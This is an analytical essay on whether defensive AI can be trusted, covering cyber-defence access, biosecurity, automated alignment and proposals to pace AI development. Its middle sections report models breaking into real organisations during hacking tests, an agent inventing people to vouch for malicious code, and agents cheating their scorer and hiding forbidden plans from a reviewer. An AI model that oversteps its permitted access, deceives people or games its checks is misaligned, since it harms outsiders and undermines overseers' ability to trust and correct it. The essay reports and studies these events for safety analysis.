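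A company can vet its users instead of relying on filters, but vetting leaves most defenders out. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced tools, but in June only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Vetting also gives two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, a great deal of influence over which organisations and governments are well defended.

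Daybreak admits more people. But some security researchers still object that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

Releasing the full model to everyone would end this disadvantage, but it would also give attackers the model before defenders had used it to fix anything. Restricting the model therefore makes most sense early on, while a few organisations repair the software that everyone else depends on. It makes less sense once attackers have a similar model, because the restrictions then mainly hold back defenders.

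As a compromise, Anthropic has since August let customers receive the results of its model's work without letting them use the model freely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a security product can run Mythos in the background and return a list of suggested patches. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. In October, Anthropic also introduced three levels of access for vetted security professionals, who can apply for the level their work requires.

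This should work well for routine repairs, since the customer knows in advance what it wants. It is less suited to an investigation like Hugging Face's, where people must follow the evidence and ask unexpected questions. A suggested patch also reveals the flaw it repairs. Anthropic intends the tool for code that customers own, but anyone can copy open-source code and present it as their own.

### Selling protection against a danger one helped create

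On 12 November, the day OpenAI presented two new security products, its president, Greg Brockman, said companies would be only as well protected as the frontier model they use. BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles* (2026) objects that OpenAI warns about the dangers of AI and then sells protection against them. Four months earlier, OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and the company now promotes GPT-6 Cyber partly by citing the model's score on that test.

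The companies' pledges also look less generous on closer inspection. Almost all of Anthropic's initial $104 million was credit for using its model. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge consists largely of cheaper access to its products, though it includes training and other help. Credits cost a company less than their face value and may turn recipients into paying customers. They are still useful to a water utility that couldn't otherwise afford the service. But overstretched maintainers need computing and people's time, and credits can't pay for the latter.

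The companies can reply that rivals would create the same danger anyway, without giving defenders a head start. The companies also didn't create the flaws. The one in OpenBSD had been there for 27 years, and a spy agency could have found it without AI. If Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, someone else would probably have built a similar model later, and OpenBSD's users might have learned about the flaw from an attack.

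This argument is a good defence of Project Glasswing, but it is weaker as a case for the race that made the project necessary. Chinese developers learn from American models, so progress at the frontier also gives attackers similar abilities sooner. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, attackers will be able to match each new frontier model within that time, whether or not maintainers have dealt with the flaws the previous one found. Slower progress would give maintainers more time to catch up.

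Brockman's claim that defenders need the frontier model is also only partly true. They need a model at least as good as the attackers' for the hardest problems, but the August letter, which OpenAI signed, recommends cheaper models for most of the work. If nobody released a stronger model for a year, defenders could keep fixing the flaws that current models can find. By the time attackers had equally good models, far fewer flaws would be left for them to use.

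### Biological defence

In biology, fixing a weakness after finding it takes even longer. A software company can send the same fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can do that with a vaccine. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year. AI might have shortened the design stage, but that was already the fastest part.

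An outbreak can grow enormously in that time. If infections double every week unchecked, one case becomes more than 65,000 after 16 weeks. A single engineered pandemic might also cause terrible losses, whereas society has survived the discovery of a thousand software flaws this year. Defenders in biology therefore have to rely more on preventing attacks.

Defenders against biological attacks have an advantage that defenders of software lack, because attackers need physical materials. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus often has to order synthetic DNA, and the supplier can refuse. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among those who have asked the US Congress to require suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences, the technology site TechYes reports. They fear that AI will help people with less expertise design and order these sequences.

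AI can help attackers get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, and it can help defenders improve that software. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins so that screening software would no longer recognise them. Many of the redesigned sequences got through. The researchers told the software's makers before the public, much as security teams do with software flaws, and worked with them on an update that caught about 97 per cent of the sequences most likely to work as toxins. But screening protects people only if all suppliers use it, because an attacker can order from one that doesn't.

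### Defensive technology outside AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports technological progress in general but thinks people should deliberately speed up the kinds that make it easier to protect a society without controlling it. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" he called this approach "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

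Many of his examples don't need advanced AI. Better ventilation and air filters remove viruses from indoor air, including unidentified ones. Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak early. Programmers can prove mathematically that important software has no flaws of a certain kind. Anthropic recommends a related measure, rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. AI can do some of this work, but people can check the result without trusting the AI.

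These defences avoid several problems with the good guy argument. An air filter works whether a virus came from a criminal, a government or a misaligned AI. Filters are also hard to turn into weapons, unlike a model that finds software flaws. But they have to be installed before an attack, so somebody has to pay for them before anything has gone wrong.

These defences would also be much less reliable against a superintelligence, which could look for a kind of attack nobody had prepared for. Buterin accepts that defensive technology might not be ready if such a system arrives within a few years. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he therefore suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to allow more time to prepare.

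## Whether the defending system can itself be trusted

An engineer can test a patch suggested by an AI model before installing it, but an agent defending a power grid against another AI may have no time to wait for an engineer. It needs enough skill to beat the attacker, access to the systems it protects, and freedom to act without asking permission at every step. A misaligned agent with the same skill, access and freedom could do enormous damage. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports Amodei's warning that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over large parts of the internet. Agents able to drive them out would probably need similar abilities and access to many of the same machines.

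Every version of the good guy argument requires some trust in the defending system. A careful company achieves little by winning the race against a careless one if its own system is misaligned, and rivals that copy its methods will also copy the flaws in those methods. A developer's good intentions don't solve the problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*.

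An imperfect defender can still be worth using. Suppose hostile AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a defender would prevent four out of five such disasters. Deploying the defender lowers the total risk if its own chance of causing a disaster is below about 8 per cent.

Misaligned AI is most likely to appear if developers don't know how to align their systems, and in that case the defending AI is probably misaligned too. The "good guy" argument is stronger when the threat is a criminal whose AI follows instructions, because that threat can exist even if alignment is easy.

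### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations over six runs. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

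In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and was told it was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the models could reach the internet. When the models came across real systems, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise.

The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on each time. In two of those runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, and never reconsidered. The malicious software it released ran on 15 real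 systems. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since it gave the models false information and saw no sign that they had goals of their own. That fairly describes much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 poorly because that model had identified the company as real. Anthropic is encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but it warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

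The distinction between the two kinds of failure matters less for a defender. A defending agent has to work out, from incomplete and sometimes false information, which machines belong to an attacker and what it is allowed to do to them. If it mistakes a hospital's server for an attacker's, it can harm the hospital while trying to follow its instructions.

### AISI's 122 runs

Two days before Anthropic's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its own research systems. It had been running a hacking test on seven models, and some of them had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The figures in AISI's *Incident Report* break down as follows:

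| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

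AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and mistakes in the set-up sometimes made the task look impossible by permitted means. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

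The results are awkward for Anthropic, whose case for competing at the frontier depends on being more careful than its rivals. They show that a company can put great emphasis on safety and still produce a model that tries to deceive strangers to finish a task. They don't show that Anthropic's models are less safe than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two weeks before, and the nine Mythos runs aren't nine independent pieces of evidence, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

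The public uses these models only with filters, and Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the break-ins that occurred during its own tests. But whether the model itself is trustworthy depends on what it does without filters, and the models that broke into real companies had all received their normal safety training. AI companies are also most willing to relax the filters for cybersecurity work, because the ordinary ones get in defenders' way. The test conditions were therefore closer to defensive work than to everyday use.

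### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic publishes its own rating of the risk that a misaligned model will cause a catastrophe. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. On 24 July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated the risk from Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, as "very low". Anthropic disclosed the break-ins six days later.

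The rating has since been "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the incidents had made the company less certain. Anthropic kept the rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 later in September and, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), for Mythos 5.2 in November.

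These ratings concern catastrophes, so a model can have a low rating and still exceed its instructions fairly often. The ratings are also a company's judgement of its own products. Thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the November rating, although he says such borderline assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes".

The argument behind the rating may not hold for much stronger systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It then claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that other safeguards would probably limit the harm. A defender able to stop a hostile superintelligence would almost certainly be good at acting covertly, so the case for trusting it would rest on the other two claims.

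The newest test results are much better. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that it was in a test, which Anthropic admits makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The scores alone don't show whether the model has become safer or better at recognising tests.

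### Using AI to align AI

AI companies hope that AI will do much of the work of making later systems trustworthy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an early trial of this by Anthropic and its collaborators. The trial covered ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users who are wrong).

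For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour. It then looked at the score and tried again, repeating this for up to two days and sharing its results with the other four. A separate program scored the methods and disqualified any that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents weren't allowed to train the model on answers from a stronger AI.

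The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' methods beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

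The comparison favours the agents because the humans had to submit an idea without testing or revising it, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also think researchers at the leading companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

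In a second trial, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one, as will be necessary if AI is to align its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training. However, the stronger model was only slightly more capable, scoring 158 on Epoch AI's capability index against Sonnet 5's 156, and it had already received some alignment-related training before the trial.

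Chen and colleagues' monitoring caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. However, the reviewer and the final check for cheating also used Opus 4.8, so the monitoring could have missed anything this model tends to overlook.

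The most important limit is that all ten failures were already measurable. Agents can't improve their score on a failure that nobody has discovered, or one too rare to appear in tests. Chen and colleagues also expect some dangerous failures to emerge only after an AI has been working for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities. Chen and colleagues haven't tested whether the improvements would last through heavy further training on other tasks.

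### Why the helper must already be trustworthy

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at AISI, examines the wider plan. Developers would first build an AI researcher and confirm that it wasn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. It would help them align and assess its successor, which would do the same for the next, until the systems were superintelligent. If the first AI researcher is scheming, it can sabotage the whole series. Even if each handover has a 95 per cent chance of going well, the chance of all ten going well in a series of ten is only about 60 per cent.

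Bowkis and colleagues mainly argue that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Deciding whether the evidence proves a powerful system safe takes judgement, and there are no known correct answers to check that judgement against. If developers train AIs to do research that people approve of, the training will remove only the mistakes people notice. Other sciences correct such mistakes through later experiments, but here the misaligned system might already be in use by the time anyone found the mistake.

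Many studies of a system may provide little more assurance than one if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose ten studies each have an even chance of missing that a system is scheming. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If they share a mistaken assumption, it could be as high as one in two. When copies of the same AI model conduct the research, they are especially likely to make the same assumptions.

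Chen and colleagues accept this distinction, and chose measurable failures partly because these are safer to hand over to AI. Their study shows that people can get useful work from an AI researcher they don't fully trust if they control how it is scored. But they then have to trust the tests, and nobody has tests good enough to certify a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions, both of which still have serious unsolved problems. Developers could train AI on research tasks that people can check and hope its good judgement carries over to harder ones, or break a hard judgement into smaller parts that people can check.

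Anthropic will wait at least two weeks after finishing a model before using it to help train the next generation, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*. This small precaution should help with faults people can find quickly. It does little about the mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues, which could survive long examination by people who had no reason to suspect them.

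### A defender without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, would rather not depend on an AI having the right goals. In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), he and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would answer questions by weighting the predictions of many theories by how likely each theory is to be true. The system would have no goals in the world, so in principle it would have no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

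Bengio's team suggests using Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was above a limit set by people.

The Mythos 5 incident shows why it would matter that the system keeps several theories in mind. Mythos 5 settled on the more convenient explanation, that it was in a simulation, and went ahead with the attack. Suppose a Scientist AI had assigned a 90 per cent probability to the model being in a simulation and 10 per cent to its being on the real internet. It would have put the chance of hitting real victims at 10 per cent, and a guardrail with a 1 per cent limit would have blocked the attack.

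It is less clear how the Scientist AI would stop somebody else's hostile AI. A guardrail restrains only the agents whose developers install it. To fight back, people would have to carry out the Scientist AI's advice themselves, perhaps too slowly, or connect the system to an agent that could. Someone could also turn it into something like an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Developers also couldn't be sure that training had produced a system without hidden goals, since they can't yet reliably inspect a model's goals. The Scientist AI may be most useful for checking defenders, including the AI researchers in Bowkis and colleagues' scenario.

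Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system, with about $30 million in donations. Anthropic's share sale raised roughly 2,700 times as much. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that LawZero's research had made him much more optimistic than a year earlier, but LawZero was still working out how to train a Scientist AI. A system without goals would also have to compete with agents that companies can already sell.

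### Whether safety work can make failure worse

A defender that passes its tests will earn more access to important systems, so a flaw the tests missed may surface only when the defender can do the most harm. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a general argument of this kind. They ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk would let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now than to let her fall from higher up.

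The argument for AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen at some point. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting only failures that kill at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make matters worse.

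If all four premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer in ways that only postpone the failure. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because most readers will find the conclusion absurd but may struggle to say which premise is wrong.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Suppose AI would do 10 units of damage if it failed early and 100 if safety work delayed the failure. If failure is certain either way, the safety work increases the expected damage tenfold. But if the safety work also gives AI a 95 per cent chance of never failing, the expected damage falls to 5 units.

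Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety can't keep up with danger for ever. Fallible people have to design and operate every safeguard, and preventing all harm takes far more precision than causing some. Even if safety and danger grow equally fast, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of failure was 10 per cent this year and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would be only about 19 per cent. Safety work would have to improve very quickly to achieve that while AI became more powerful.

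The second premise also has a limit, as Cappelen and colleagues note. The climber can't die more than once, so beyond a certain height a longer climb makes the fall no worse. If AI is already powerful enough to kill everyone when it fails, postponing the failure at least gives people more years to live and to look for a solution. But the philosophers think this limit may not apply to AI, because some fates could be worse than extinction.

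One reply to the third premise is that a worse first failure might teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make each failure worse, they do so again after every lesson. But people might learn enough from one failure to prevent the next. Even so, the original reply is a strange defence of safety work, because smaller failures can teach people too. AISI, for example, began building tighter internet controls and live monitoring after its agents took unsanctioned actions. Tests are meant to provide such lessons without harming anyone, although several in 2026 didn't stay contained.

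Another reply is that preventing smaller disasters saves lives even if a larger one is coming. Cappelen and colleagues partly accept this, but point out that AI that looks safe attracts more money, which could make the larger disaster happen sooner. This danger applies especially to companies that sell safety and use the proceeds to build stronger models.

Measures that limit the damage are the best answer to the puzzle. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could limit the damage from a very powerful AI, but they concede in their climbing analogy that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could also grab them as she fell. For a defending agent, this would mean giving it only the access each job requires, however well it has behaved, and keeping a way to shut it off. But an agent with so little access may be too weak to stop a hostile one.

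## Slowing down together instead of racing

The good guy argument assumes that a company that slows down lets its rivals get ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this reason in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause. Futurism quotes him telling TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". If a company could check that its competitors were slowing down too, it could slow down without falling behind.

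The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a company slows down for six months while a rival secretly carries on. If nobody notices, the company falls six months behind, which is more than the usual gap between the leading American companies. If inspectors discover the cheating within a month and the agreement then lets everyone speed up again, the company loses about a month plus the time it needs to restart. The rival also has less reason to cheat, because it gains so little.

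### From an open letter to a draft law

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their stated reason was that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict how much this will speed up progress.

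The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That made the letter easy to support, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

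In September Amodei went further and said that companies must slow down. He stressed that pacing, as he uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. It means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outsiders confirming that companies have done so. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
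3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman and Musk both welcomed the essay, though only Altman promised to do anything about it.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five principles. It builds on his call in June for compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises the principles, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes what Anthropic says it has done without waiting for a law.

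| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest step so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
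| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outside assessors | A METR team has worked there since October |
| Speed limit on AI that improves AI | Possibly 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | Safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further | Has delayed training its next model from November to January, or later if safety work isn't ready |

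Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

### How much a waiting period slows things down

The speed limit is the most specific of the five principles, so its effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a company normally needs four months to develop a new model, and each model helps build the next. The table shows how many models the company could produce in a year at that pace, and how many it could produce after AI has cut the four months to one.

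| Waiting period | Models a year, four months' work each | Models a year, one month's work each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 |

If AI made the work four times as fast, a 90-day wait would keep the company at its current three models a year, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would let the pace almost triple. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that even the longer periods are "too fast", and that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

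The real effect would probably be smaller than the table suggests. During the wait, a company could keep doing research with its previous model. A rule that applies only to much more capable models also gives companies a reason to release many small improvements, none of which triggers it.

### Slow down, stop or carry on

Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because people would lose the benefits, and because he believes careful developers can build AI safely. He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause came too early, and compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

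Only the first of the three reasons depends on who takes part. Thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, his disagreement with people who want to stop is mainly about whether such an agreement can be reached. If he wouldn't, he needs a stronger case that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, and that it would notice in time if it couldn't.

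The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found, wants AI development stopped. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone could use to train AI. Governments would track AI chips and check how people use them. They would also ban some research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. People could keep using today's AI. The researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

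US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. According to Common Dreams, Sanders argued that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not merely slow down.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a more technical objection to pacing. A regulator who approves models one at a time must be able to tell which are dangerous, and they argue that nobody can do this reliably. Companies might then continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". A halt can start without such a test, but it needs a definition of what to ban. Unless the halt is permanent, someone will eventually have to decide that a system is safe enough to build.

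Others think slowing down is needless or harmful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect people to stay in control of AI, and they expect its large effects to take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse, partly by deepening the inequality that new technologies often bring. They would rather make society more resilient.

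Faster progress inside AI companies doesn't refute their view, since they distinguish inventing methods from adopting them. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for their view, because those agents did damage before anyone had adopted them. Even so, better security could have limited this kind of harm.

Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take a position between these. In their Noahpinion article *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they point out that the employees' letter relies on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They are unsure about the claims but want the government to prepare anyway, with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

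### Choosing something to limit

An agreement to slow down needs a numerical limit. Computing power is the obvious candidate because it requires chips and electricity, which outsiders can measure. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. If the computing needed for a given result halves every year, after three years a fixed limit allows a model that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start.

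OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that models' new abilities come from better prediction. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI better.

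Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki himself admits. Companies test their models on different texts, so their perplexity figures aren't comparable. Perplexity also doesn't measure performance on any task that people care about, and it misses the large gains from training a model to reason step by step. A company could therefore stay under the limit while making its models far more capable.

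The last weakness is that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Suppose a model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, falls from 1.7 to 1.6. The model has eliminated half of its avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 1.5, but only a seventh if it is 1. A regulator who saw only the two losses couldn't tell whether the change was a breakthrough or a routine improvement.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) still considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly right but thinks it is much better than computing power, since it also captures gains in efficiency. Amodei has welcomed perplexity too. Companies could combine several imperfect measures and stop at whichever limit they reached first. This obstacle therefore looks solvable, though nobody has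 yet proposed a figure for the first limit.

### Checking that everyone complies

Verification inside American companies depends mostly on whether they let embedded evaluators read training records and question staff about their work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Paperwork alone is easier to game. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept its own policy alongside it, and he expects less scrupulous companies to exploit that kind of gap.

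OpenAI's proposal lacks this step and would leave the decision to an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei would leave it to the law. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They called on every frontier developer to promise never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

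Inspectors enforcing an agreement between hostile countries can't count on anyone's cooperation. In a 2023 paper, "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?", the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check that the record matched the copies.

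Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a secret project uses 1 per cent of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the project's chips. Sampling can't find undeclared chips, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory, which is feasible while only a few factories can make the most advanced ones.

In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify an international agreement, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually check large-scale AI development this way, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test much of the technology. The employees' letter asks governments to work on this technical obstacle. Governments could reduce it by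 paying for the research now, before they agree on any limit.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell, and a good motive doesn't necessarily excuse them. In 1978 an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their models might have to make a similar argument.

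Each AI company can legally slow down on its own, and companies can share safety research and jointly lobby for a law. Obeying that law wouldn't be collusion. The greatest legal risk comes from a private agreement about how long to delay products or how fast to improve them, which is close to what OpenAI has in mind. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

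Congress could remove this obstacle by passing an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already protects companies that join certain voluntary agreements under government supervision. Legislators would have to prevent companies from using the exemption to keep prices high or shut out newcomers, but the exemption wouldn't require any new technology.

### Those who stay out

A company that refuses to join an agreement could be the careless rival that the others fear. A law would solve this within the United States by binding every company there, but the government hasn't passed one. Trump has refused to slow AI development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

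The companies also differ in how much they want a limit. Meta employees signed the July letter, although Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence will exist whatever anyone decides. The day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on AI that improves itself, Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, credited such AI for the progress of its newest Gemini model.

This could change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift with the midterm elections and that calls for new restrictions are growing. But a new majority in Congress still couldn't easily pass a law that the president opposed.

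Amodei would pressure countries outside the agreement, mainly through the chip export controls he already supports. Thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions even without China.

The same pressure makes it harder to persuade China to accept a treaty. If the United States keeps its export controls while both countries slow down, China would be agreeing to stay behind. It might accept because an uncontrolled AI would threaten China too, or because it got something in return, such as access to some chips. Amodei's plan keeps the export controls, which rules out offering chips.

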